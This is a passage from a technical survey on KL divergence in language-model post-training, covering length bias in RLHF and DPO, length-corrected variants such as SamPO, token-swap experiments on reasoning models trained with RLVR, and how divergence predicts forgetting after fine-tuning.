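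In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), Tang and Munos show what the second arrangement leaves out. The gradient of the sequence-level KL, which tells the program how to change the model's parameters, has two parts:

$$\nabla\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla\mathrm{KL}_t\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\sum_{s>t}\log\frac{\pi(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})}\Big]$$

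The first part changes the probabilities at each position while keeping the preceding text fixed. The second accounts for each token's effect on the divergence at later positions. A per-token penalty in the loss supplies at most the first part.

The missing part of the gradient causes most of the pressure on length. Suppose the policy and the base model both stop at a certain point half the time, and continuing adds 100 tokens at 0.05 nats each. The per-token KL of the decision to stop is zero, so a penalty in the loss does not affect that decision. The full gradient also includes the 5 nats that come from continuing. At a beta of 0.05, it pushes the policy toward stopping as strongly as a reward of 0.25 for stopping would.

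A penalty in the loss can still restrain length, since it pulls the policy's probability of stopping back toward the base model's. But it does not lower the probability of continuing to account for the divergence that the extra text would add. If the reward model favours length, we therefore expect longer answers with the penalty in the loss than with the same penalty in the reward.

Putting the averaged penalty in the loss also removes the incentive to pad. Extra tokens still lower the reported average, but training doesn't reward the policy for producing them. *Distill Where the Student Goes* uses this arrangement, and deliberately leaves out the second part of the gradient because estimates of it are noisy. However, averaging also divides the pull on each token by the length of the output, so the phrasing of long answers can drift more than that of short ones.

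Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a beta of 0.001. They found nearly the same trade-off between reward and KL whether they used Schulman's formula in the loss or a correct estimate of the per-token gradient. In another experiment, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, so the divergence was much larger. Methods that included the missing part, the effect on later tokens, then reduced the sequence-level KL faster than the best per-token method.

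*A Comedy of Estimators* compares the two placements by the accuracy of the trained models. At a beta of 0.05, a Qwen model scored a relative 6 percent higher on mathematics, and 19 percent higher on science questions outside its training data, when the plain log-ratio was in the reward than when Schulman's formula was in the loss. For a Llama model, the gains were 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on science. Later tokens alone can't explain the difference, because Schulman's formula in the loss also minimizes the KL taken in the opposite direction at each position. Both papers measured reward, KL or accuracy, not length, so only the derivation supports the expected effect on length.

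Some developers control length with a separate term. *Distill Where the Student Goes* includes a small length penalty in its reward to discourage runaway outputs. The report on NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) says that responses can lengthen rapidly during RLHF. It describes an adjustment that compares the 16 responses to each prompt, giving shorter ones a bonus and longer ones a deduction. The adjustments average to zero within the group. The reasoning and the final answer have separate coefficients, so the developers can cut redundant reasoning without shortening the answer.

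## DPO: preference pairs of unequal length

Researchers at Stanford introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in 2023 as a simpler alternative to RLHF with PPO. It trains a policy directly on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen by a rater and one rejected, without a separate reward model. The loss compares two log-ratios, each summed over the tokens of an answer, so a difference in length can affect what the policy learns.

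### From a reward to a log-ratio

DPO starts from the exponential rule for the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. Solving that rule for the reward, with *Z*(*x*) as the constant that rescales the probabilities, gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, and the log-ratio determines that reward up to a constant for each prompt. The log-ratio term is called the implicit reward.

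DPO also assumes that the probability of a rater preferring one answer to another is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is also standard for training reward models. The constant is the same for both answers, so it cancels. For a chosen answer *y*<sub>w</sub> and a rejected answer *y*<sub>l</sub>, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

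The margin *m* is zero at the start of training, when the policy equals the base model. Each update pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, with a weight proportional to σ(−β*m*). Pairs with a large positive margin therefore have little further effect.

DPO computes each of these log-ratios on a fixed text, which another model or a person may have written, whereas a KL divergence is an average over the policy's own outputs. Unlike a KL, both log-ratios can be negative. Papers often call them KL divergences anyway. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024), for instance, describes the margin as a difference between two sequence-level KLs.

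Developers often fine-tune the base model on the chosen answers before DPO, so these answers resemble samples from the base model. The average log-ratio on the chosen answers is then roughly minus the KL from the base model to the policy, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) points out. This average falls as the policy moves away from the base model, so even the chosen answers become less probable on average.

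### A margin from length alone

Suppose the chosen answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200, and the policy assigns each token in both answers a log-probability 0.02 nats higher than the base model does. The log-ratios are 8 and 4 nats, so the margin is 4 nats, even though the increase per token is the same in both answers. At a beta of 0.1, this margin lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.51. If the loss used the average log-ratio per token instead, the margin would be zero.

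A policy can produce a gap like this by learning to stop later. Suppose the base model ends an answer with probability 0.5 percent at every position, and training halves this to 0.25 percent. Each token that continues the answer then gains 0.0025 nats. The end symbol loses 0.69 nats in both answers, so that loss cancels when they are compared. The longer answer therefore gains 0.5 nats relative to the shorter one, and the policy's own answers become twice as long on average.

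Lu and colleagues argue that the sum makes DPO-trained models wordy even without a preference for length in the data. They say DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen answer is longer, so the model learns too much from that pair, and underestimates it when the chosen answer is shorter, so the model learns too little.

The formula for the update only partly supports this. A longer answer contributes more tokens, but the weight on the pair shrinks as the margin grows. In the example, the weight is 0.40 when the long answer is chosen and 0.60 when the short answer is chosen. The direction of the error also depends on the sign of the log-ratios. If training has lowered the log-probability of every token by 0.02 nats, the margin when the long answer is chosen is −4 nats instead of 4.

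### SamPO: comparing equal numbers of tokens

Lu and colleagues considered two ways to remove the dependence on length. The first divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length, then multiplies both results by the pair's average length to restore the scale. The second, which they named SamPO, randomly samples as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one has, and sums the longer answer's log-ratios over only those tokens.

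If the log-ratio averages 0.03 nats per token in a chosen answer of 400 tokens and 0.02 in a rejected answer of 200, the ordinary margin is 8 nats. Averaging reduces it to 3 nats, and sampling reduces it to about 2, depending on which tokens are drawn.

Lu and colleagues prefer sampling because averaging smooths out the variation among tokens. Suppose a decisive token in the 400-token answer has a log-ratio of 3 nats. Averaging always counts it as 2.25 nats, while sampling counts it in full half the time and otherwise leaves it out. Neither method distinguishes tokens that change the answer from tokens that change only the phrasing.

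To test their diagnosis, they divided a preference dataset into 27,000 pairs with a longer chosen answer and 27,000 with a shorter one. They trained Tulu 2, a model with 13 billion parameters, on each set. Its average score on five benchmarks was 49.7 before training. DPO raised it to 51.0 with the longer chosen answers but lowered it to 40.6 with the shorter ones. SamPO prevented this collapse, with scores of 50.8 and 49.7 respectively. The length of the chosen answer therefore strongly affects DPO. The collapse fits better with the larger weight that DPO gives to pairs with a low margin, which makes it push hard against the long rejected answers. If DPO had merely learned too little from the pairs with shorter chosen answers, the score should have stayed near 49.7.

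The next table shows the results of training on all the pairs. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of a reference model, and the win rates include a correction for length.

| Tulu 2, 13 billion parameters | Mean length in tokens | Five benchmarks | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 262 | 49.7 | 10.0% |
| DPO | 372 | 52.8 | 15.0% |
| Averaging | 283 | 52.4 | 14.5% |
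| SamPO | 339 | 53.0 | 17.6% |

Averaging removed about 80 percent of the length that DPO added, while SamPO removed only 30 percent. GPT-4 still scored SamPO higher, even after the correction.

SamPO's effect on length also varied between settings. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DPO left the average length unchanged at about 420 tokens, while SamPO reduced it to 375 and raised the length-corrected win rate from 23 to 32 percent. With a small model trained on dialogues, SamPO's answers averaged 113 tokens and DPO's 250. But when the same model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, SamPO's summaries were longer, averaging 70 tokens to DPO's 54.

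### An explicit charge for length

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract α units of reward for each token from the original objective. Deriving the DPO loss again adds one term to the margin:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

Here |*y*| is the length of an answer in tokens. Adding to the margin when the chosen answer is longer discourages length, because it makes the update on that pair smaller. With α at 0.01, a chosen answer that is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 2 to the quantity inside σ. In the earlier example, this lowers the weight on the pair from 0.40 to 0.08. If the rater had chosen the shorter answer, the weight would rise from 0.60 to 0.92. The policy therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the rater chose the shorter answer.

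Park and colleagues tested the term on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using the same kinds of dialogues and Reddit summaries as Lu and colleagues later did. The answers raters chose were slightly longer than those they rejected, averaging 80 tokens versus 76 in the dialogues and 38 versus 35 in the summaries. Yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the added term, answers were only slightly longer than before DPO.

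They also asked whether length is a proxy for KL divergence. If so, policies with answers of the same length should have about the same KL. They compared policies trained with the length term and a low beta to policies trained without it at a beta of 0.5. The average lengths matched, but the policies with the length term had significantly higher KLs and win rates. Something other than length must account for much of the divergence, and it seems to have improved the answers.

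Length still made a large difference within one pair of training runs. On the dialogues, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers in the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked there, while its length and KL kept rising. After two passes, the run with the length term had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with less than 40 percent of the KL and almost half the length. If the KL is a sum over tokens, halving the length at the same divergence per token would leave about 50 percent of the KL. Shorter answers could therefore account for most of the reduction, and lower divergence per token for the rest.

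Park and colleagues found that length had little correlation with the implicit reward on the training pairs, but explained 30 to 46 percent of its variance on the policy's own answers. They interpret this as a sign that DPO exploits length outside its training data. But some correlation would arise even if the policy did not favor long answers, because the implicit reward on its own answers, divided by beta, is the plain log-ratio estimate of the KL, and each further token adds a non-negative amount to that estimate on average. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that length still explained 19 to 37 percent of the variance in 11 of Park and colleagues' 12 settings with a length penalty, and this per-token accumulation may be why.

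### Lower KL in total or per token

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024), Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues compare DPO with two methods that average over tokens. They introduce the first, LN-DPO, which divides each log-ratio in the DPO loss by the length of the answer. The second, SimPO, is an earlier method that uses the policy's average log-probability per token, without the base model, and requires the chosen answer to lead the rejected one by a fixed amount.

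They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with many combinations of settings and scored its answers with a reward model. The best runs of the three methods scored similarly. In the table, KL is the summed log-ratio on generated answers, and the last column divides it by the mean length.

| Method | Mean length in tokens | KL in nats | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 120 | 55.0 | 0.46 |
| LN-DPO | 101 | 40.7 | 0.40 |
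| SimPO | 92 | 43.6 | 0.47 |

SimPO had 21 percent less KL than DPO, but its answers were 23 percent shorter, so its KL per token was slightly higher. LN-DPO's KL fell by more than its answer length did, so its KL per token was about 12 percent lower than DPO's. Judged by total KL, both methods stayed closer to the base model than DPO did, but SimPO's reduction came entirely from its shorter answers.

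These results are for the best run of each method on one model. Among the top tenth of runs, DPO had the lowest KL, because many of its runs had barely learned anything. Ahrabian and colleagues generated the answers at a temperature of 0.7, which favours tokens to which the policy assigns high probability, so the estimates are probably higher than the KL of the policy itself.

A later comparison, in *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), measured the KL per token. It used MultiPref, a dataset with judgments from 227 identified annotators. The paper's own method estimates how strongly annotators favour an answer at least 1.5 times as long as the other and adds this estimate to the margin, so the policy does not have to account for that part of the preference. The table gives results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Its last column, length times KL per token, is only approximate.

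| Method | Mean length in tokens | KL per token | Approximate total KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | – | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.033 | 12.7 nats |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.044 | 18.5 nats |
| DPO with a length term | 311 | 0.035 | 10.9 nats |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 0.033 | 11.3 nats |

The length term slightly raises the KL per token but lowers the total KL, so whether it keeps the policy closer to the base model depends on which of the two is used. SamPO has a higher KL than DPO both per token and in total. With an 8-billion-parameter model, SamPO's answers were about as long as DPO's, and its KL per token was again higher, at 0.022 against 0.018.

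These experiments partly support Lu and colleagues' diagnosis. The annotators favoured long answers and answers with Markdown formatting about equally, but DPO added 96 tokens to the average answer and hardly changed how often answers used Markdown. DPO therefore seems to amplify length in particular. However, equalising the number of tokens did not solve the problem on this dataset, so the sum over tokens is unlikely to be the only cause.

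The explicit length term overcorrected, so that after training the policy's implicit reward favoured shorter answers more than the annotators did. At the originally published strength of 0.02, the average answer shrank to 138 tokens and the share of answers with Markdown rose from 0.58 to 0.70. Once length is no longer rewarded, training may instead reinforce another stylistic feature that raters like.

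### Over-optimisation remains

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether length explains why DPO policies get worse as they diverge further. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses. They used seven values of beta for each to produce a range of KLs. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones.

Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, much like the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' RLHF experiments, and the same formula fitted the data. At low beta, the policies typically did best after only a quarter of an epoch, then got worse as their KL kept rising.

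Adding the length term to DPO with the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the trade-off between win rate and KL, but the win rate still fell at high KL. This suggests that extra length did not cause the whole decline. Rafailov and colleagues say that the term may even have made over-optimisation worse. The policy trained with the term had higher length-corrected win rates, but it did worse than ordinary DPO at low KL.

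Length explained more of the variation in the log-ratio for the smallest model and for policies with a low KL. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy with little capacity, or little room to diverge, relies on simple features such as length. The pattern fits Park and colleagues' observation that answers grow early in training. A larger KL therefore does not imply that length accounts for a larger share of it.

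They argue that over-optimisation happens because the loss leaves much of the policy undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers, and in the data one rater prefers the first to the second and another prefers the second to the first. The loss is lowest when the first two answers have equal log-ratios. A policy that gives each of them half the probability satisfies this, but so does one that moves nearly all its probability to the third answer, which no rater has seen. The PPO objective would penalise that move, because it measures divergence on the policy's own outputs. DPO measures log-ratios only on the answers in its data, so adjusting them for length cannot prevent probability from moving to other answers.

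### The averaged loss in recent models

Developers now use both the summed and the averaged versions of the loss. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) sums the log-ratios when training a Llama model and averages them for OLMo 2, an open model whose own recipe also averages them. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of averaged losses for the LFM2 models. According to the tutorial *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the summed version is still more common in production and averaging can impair instruction following, but the tutorial gives no data for either claim.

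Averaging is most attractive when length predicts which answer was chosen. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), 378 of the 549 training pairs teach a style, and the researchers average because a policy could otherwise satisfy those pairs through length alone. These pairs are meant to change the wording, so a low wording KL would suggest that training had failed.

The benefits for answer quality are less clear. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) compares the losses on three models, using a benchmark without a length correction. Plain averaged DPO had a win rate 0.4 to 1.6 points lower than summed DPO on all three. With an extra regularisation term, averaged DPO had a higher win rate than summed DPO on one of the models.

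Averaging also changes the meaning of beta. With the averaged loss, beta is often set to 5, as in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025). For the implicit rewards of two equally long answers to differ by one unit, their average log-ratios must then differ by 0.2 nats per token. That is a total margin of 60 nats for 300-token answers and 2,000 nats for 10,000-token answers. With the summed loss and a beta of 0.1, the margin is 10 nats at any length. These margins show how much more the averaged loss lets long answers shift in total, although they are not KLs.

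The difference is especially large for reasoning models. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) applied averaged DPO at a beta of 5 to a one-billion-parameter mathematics model, using pairs of reasoning traces. The chosen traces came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected traces from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They used averaging so that the loss would not favour longer or shorter responses.

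The model may still have learned to reason at greater length. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, DPO raised its accuracy on three of seven benchmarks and lowered it on four. With twice the limit, DPO raised accuracy on all seven, by 4 to 9 points. On one of them, BeyondAIME, accuracy was 2 points higher with the larger limit before DPO and 14 points higher after it. Longer reasoning that often ran past the smaller limit would explain these results, although other evaluation settings also differed between the two limits. Averaging removes the advantage that a long answer gets from its number of tokens, but a policy can still learn from the chosen answers to write more. Here the extra text seems to have helped the model solve problems.

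## Reasoning training: small word changes that alter the answer

Developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train models to reason. In RLVR, a program gives a reward of 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. The reward doesn't depend on wording, but small changes in wording can alter the answer, so the divergence they add isn't always wasted. The strongest evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers swapped tokens between a trained model and its base model. A few dozen swaps, many between words that look interchangeable, were enough to produce or remove the whole gain in accuracy.

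### Training without a KL penalty

GRPO, the usual algorithm for RLVR, typically includes a KL penalty. DAPO, a later variant, removes it. DAPO also loosens GRPO's limit on how much a single update can raise a token's probability, and it skips problems where the sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

A KL penalty summed over a long chain of reasoning can outweigh a reward of at most 1. Suppose training changes 280 token choices in a response, and each adds 0.37 nats, as in the "big" and "large" example, for a total of about 100 nats. With a beta of 0.05, the penalty is about 5, five times the reward for a correct answer, while with a beta of 0.001 it is about 0.1.

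*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that even without a KL penalty, the policy stays close to the base model at most positions. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, with two versions trained by RLVR, one using DAPO and the other, SimpleRL, using GRPO with tighter constraints. Both trained models wrote solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and the researchers measured how much their next-token probabilities differed from the base model's at every position.

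They used the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(\pi+\pi_{\text{base}})$$

Meng and colleagues preferred Jensen-Shannon divergence to KL because it is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. It also stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability. This mattered because they kept only the most probable tokens at each position, up to a combined probability of 70 percent, to match how they sampled the text.

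Divergence was near zero at more than 83 percent of positions under DAPO and more than 98 percent under SimpleRL. DAPO's lack of a penalty and its looser limit on updates may each explain some of the difference. When Meng and colleagues trained a smaller model twice without a penalty, the run with the tighter limit changed fewer positions.

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a reason for the sparsity. In DAPO, the push on the model's output scores at a position is proportional to one minus the probability of the sampled token. For the same reward, a token with a probability of 99 percent gets one fiftieth of the push that a token at 50 percent gets, so positions where the model is already confident hardly change.

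Meng and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train the same base model on 42,000 examples distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Far more positions had a high divergence than under DAPO, and the divergence was elevated throughout the response.

These results don't give the sequence-level KL. Per-position JS values, unlike KL values, don't add up to a total for the whole output, and the cap on JS hides how large the biggest changes are. When two distributions are close, the KL is about four times the JS divergence, so a JS divergence of 0.01 at every position would mean a KL of about 40 nats over 1,000 tokens. Dropping the less probable tokens can also hide changes. If training raises a token's probability from 75 to 99 percent, the KL is 0.24 nats, but the measured divergence is zero because both truncated distributions contain only that token. Meng and colleagues saw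 similar patterns when they repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions, so truncation doesn't explain the sparsity.

### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether the few divergent positions matter, Meng and colleagues let the base model write a solution and measured the JS divergence before each token. Where it exceeded a threshold (0.03 for SimpleRL and 0.08 for DAPO), they drew the next token from the trained model instead, then let the base model continue. They also did the reverse, inserting the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions. They limited the number of swaps to see how accuracy changed with each additional one.

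The table shows how many tokens had to change in an average response for one model to roughly match the other's accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Swap | Tokens changed | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL's tokens into the base model's text | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base model's tokens into SimpleRL's text | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO's tokens into the base model's text | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
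| Base model's tokens into DAPO's text | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

The counts exclude swaps in which the second model drew the same token as the first. About half of the SimpleRL swaps were of this kind, so the 38 changes took 75 interventions. DAPO needed more changes partly because its responses were longer, at roughly 3,500 tokens compared with 1,000 for SimpleRL.

Accuracy rose or fell smoothly as the number of swaps grew, so no single token accounted for the gain. On the 2025 competition, swapping in 13 of SimpleRL's tokens raised the base model's accuracy from 5 percent to over 14 percent, slightly above SimpleRL's own 12.7 percent.

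The choice of positions mattered a great deal, since accuracy improved only slowly when Meng and colleagues replaced tokens at random positions with DAPO's. But the two models agree in most positions, so this comparison hardly tests the effect of random rewording. We also can't infer the effect of an average change of phrasing from the main experiment, because it swapped tokens only at positions selected for high divergence.

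Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, report an even cleaner result on an easier set of problems. They had the base model always write its most probable token, and replaced that token wherever the trained model's top choice differed, which was at 1.0 to 4.1 percent of positions. This matched the trained model's accuracy exactly for all four pairs of models. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because it was almost guaranteed, since replacing every token on which the models disagree produces the text that the trained model would have written. As a more informative control, they inserted random tokens from the base model's top 20 at the same positions, which did no better than the base model alone.

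Meng and colleagues sampled tokens from the models, so the mixed text wasn't a copy of the trained model's output. Their result therefore doesn't follow from the set-up in the same way.

### Interchangeable words and interchangeable continuations

Most of the base model's tokens that spoiled the trained model's solutions were plausible in context. Meng and colleagues observe that even tokens a human reader would treat as equivalent can lead the model into different reasoning. Each new token depends on the text the model has already written, so two wordings with the same meaning can be followed by different calculations.

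Two words can mean the same thing in a finished text but have different effects on the rest of a model's output. These effects depend on the model, so a reader can't judge them from the words alone.

A change in wording can also change how often a model reaches the right answer. Suppose a base model begins its next step with "So" or "Then", each half the time. It reaches the right answer 10 percent of the time after "So" and 50 percent of the time after "Then", or 30 percent overall. Training raises the probability of "Then" to 90 percent and changes nothing else. The model now answers correctly 46 percent of the time, and its KL from the base model is 0.37 nats.

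If we sort the outputs into right and wrong answers, the meaning-level KL is only 0.06 nats and the other 0.31 nats are wording KL. But undoing the wording change would lose the entire gain.

The earlier result about the exact optimum still holds. An ideal policy could reach 46 percent with a KL of 0.06 nats. It would raise the probability of "Then" only to 58 percent and get the rest of the gain by favouring correct continuations at later tokens, whichever word came first. A real network may be unable to distinguish correct continuations from incorrect ones at every later step, and shifting an early word may be the easiest improvement to learn. A trained model may therefore need some wording KL to reach the correct answers.

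Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a base model with 4 billion parameters using GRPO, after which its solutions typically began "Alright, I have this problem". When they made the original base model start with "Alright" and write the rest by itself, its accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0 to 13.2 percent, about a third of the way to the trained model's 19.3 percent. The word contains no mathematics, but perhaps the pretraining data included many careful solutions that began this way, so that the opening makes similar text more likely.

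The size of this effect is uncertain. The base model's accuracy varied between 8.2 and 10.3 percent across runs, and extending the opening by one word, to "Alright, I", raised it to only 11.6 percent. But *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that forcing such an opening recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning in its runs. In those runs, the KL between the trained and base models was highest in the first two positions of the response.

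Zhang and colleagues also swapped in the trained model's top token wherever it differed from the base model's, at about 4 percent of positions, and let the base model sample the rest. Accuracy reached 18.4 percent, compared with 14.7 percent when they used the base model's own top token at the same positions, after the same opening. The trained model's particular choices therefore helped, beyond the effect of not sampling randomly at those positions.

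Zhang and colleagues sorted all 9,099 swaps that changed the text of successful solutions to 19 problems the base model had always failed. About 75 percent were ordinary content words, a group they describe as paraphrase and wording. Numbers made up 2 percent, and openings, pauses such as "Wait" and a related prefix together made up less than 3 percent.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the categories separately, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from paraphrases. The 75 percent is also a residual category for everything that didn't fit elsewhere. A few numbers and pauses might have produced the entire gain. An experiment that swapped only tokens independently judged to be synonyms would come closer to settling this.

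Copying a conspicuous habit of the trained model doesn't work either. The trained model wrote "Wait" nearly six times per solution, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted the word into the base model's text wherever a section heading followed a formula, accuracy fell to 4.5 percent. The same word can prompt a useful check or derail a sound argument depending on where it appears, so no list of words can separate useful divergence from stylistic habit.

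All of these tests used mathematics, where one wrong step can make the final answer wrong. Changing a word may do less harm in a reply to an ordinary question.

### How much divergence the gain needs

In the first type of swap experiment, Meng and colleagues kept more than 90 percent of the base model's tokens and still reached the trained model's accuracy. Any divergence at those positions apparently did not affect the score.

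The chain rule limits how large this remainder can be. For a version of the method that swaps wherever the per-token KL exceeds a threshold ε, Meng and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{mixed model}\,\|\,\text{trained model})\le\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

where *N*₀ is the number of positions without a swap. With a threshold of 0.05 nats and 950 such positions, the mixed model could be up to 47.5 nats from the trained one. They expect the real figure to be much lower, because the models nearly agree at most positions. Nobody has yet divided the total KL of a reasoning model into a part that raises accuracy and a part that doesn't.

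Training also seems to remove more variety than accuracy requires. Across 16 attempts at a problem, Zhang and colleagues counted 15.6 different openings from the base model, 3.2 from the trained model and 9.7 from a mixture of the two, taking the first 300 characters as the opening. In a larger run, the mixture was nearly as accurate as the trained model on a single attempt. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5 percent of the problems at least once, against 61.4 percent for the trained model. Chance could have produced part of the trained model's loss of variety, since GRPO tends to favour whichever correct output is already more common.

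A large KL divergence at a position is only a rough sign that something important changed there. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* compares several rules for choosing which of the base model's tokens to replace. The best rule replaced a sampled token if the trained model gave it a much lower probability than the base model did. This recovered the trained model's accuracy with about 10 percent of tokens replaced, while choosing positions by KL required clearly more replacements. Part of the difference may be that a rule based on KL also replaces tokens that are still likely under the trained model.

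A word choice can also affect the chance of a correct answer while adding very little to the total KL divergence. Suppose two phrasings are equally common, but one leads to a correct answer 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. Among the correct outputs, they appear in a ratio of 60 to 40. A policy that matched this ratio would diverge by only 0.02 nats at that position, even though the choice changes the chance of success by 20 percentage points.

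RLVR also does not always produce sparse changes. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) applied the JS measure to models trained with GRPO and with RLRT, the paper's own method, which reverses self-distillation. When the model solves a problem, RLRT gives extra credit to the tokens that were less likely under a copy of the model that was shown a correct solution, on the theory that these tokens reflect the model's own way of reaching the answer.

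On 30 hard problems, the model trained with GRPO stayed close to the base model at most positions. Where the JS divergence exceeded 0.1, the two models still shared about 80 percent of their most probable tokens. The model trained with RLRT had many more such positions, and only about half of its top 20 tokens there were also in the base model's top 20. It was over ten times as likely as the GRPO model to promote a token that the base model had given a probability below 0.001.

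RLRT also scored higher than GRPO. Starting from a base model with 8 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues reached 27.9 percent on AIME 2024 with RLRT and 19.8 percent with GRPO. The gap on AIME 2025 was smaller, at 18.8 to 17.5 percent. They did not measure how much of the extra divergence came from wording, or whether less divergence would have produced the same scores. But a divergence limit just high enough to allow the GRPO model would probably have excluded the more accurate RLRT model.

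## Fine-tuning on another author's wording and the loss of older skills

Supervised fine-tuning changes more tokens than reinforcement learning does, partly because a model that trains on someone else's answers also learns that author's phrasing. Further training often makes a model worse at things it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Models that diverge more from the base model on the new task tend to forget more, so the divergence may matter even if the new answers are just as good. Some researchers have tried to prevent forgetting by having the model rewrite the training answers in its own words, with mixed results. In most of these experiments, the base model, where the new training starts, is already instruction-tuned.

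On a test that scores only the final answer, a change in wording can't directly lower the model's score. Learning to phrase solutions differently on a new task can therefore lower it only indirectly, if the updates that change the phrasing also change the model's answers to other questions.

### Predicting forgetting from the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which they ran with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. For supervised fine-tuning, they used solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and by GPT-4o for chemistry, and kept only those with the correct final answer. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six benchmarks of older skills, including general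 knowledge, instruction following and programming.

As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on older tasks barely changed under GRPO but fell under supervised fine-tuning, most sharply for mathematics. On the chemistry questions, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost older skills as supervised fine-tuning raised their accuracy.

The best predictor of this loss was the KL divergence on the new task, taken from the base model to the tuned one. The RLHF penalty uses the opposite direction. In the direction used here, the KL is large when the tuned model has almost stopped writing things that the base model often wrote. In the earlier example with 40 choices of phrasing, the total KL is 20.5 nats in this direction instead of 14.8, and phrasing again accounts for over 99 percent.

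Among the language models, a quadratic function of KL explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. Longer or more aggressive training could increase both KL and forgetting, so this fit alone doesn't show that divergence causes forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues ran a more controlled test with a small image network. It learned to classify pictures of clothing and to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. The researchers then trained it further on digits only and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

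The interchangeable labels correspond to interchangeable phrasings. One version of supervised training labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another randomly chose 0 or 4 for each even digit and 1 or 5 for each odd one. If the network initially gives an even digit's five correct labels equal probability, always answering 0 adds log 5, or 1.61 nats, in the usual direction of KL. Splitting the answers evenly between 0 and 4 adds 0.92 nats. All of this corresponds to wording KL, because every label is correct.

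The two labelings led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. But when Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL, the results from both labelings and from reinforcement learning fell on the same curve, which explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. KL in the usual direction explained 93 percent, and measures of how far the network's weights moved explained at most 58 percent. They also drew labels from the always-correct distribution closest to the network's original one. This distribution keeps the original odds among correct labels, and supervised training on labels drawn from it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

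This is good evidence that an unnecessary preference among equally correct outputs can harm an unrelated skill. However, the network used the same ten outputs for digits and clothing, so training it to always answer 0 may interfere with classifying clothing more directly than new phrasing interferes with a skill such as programming.

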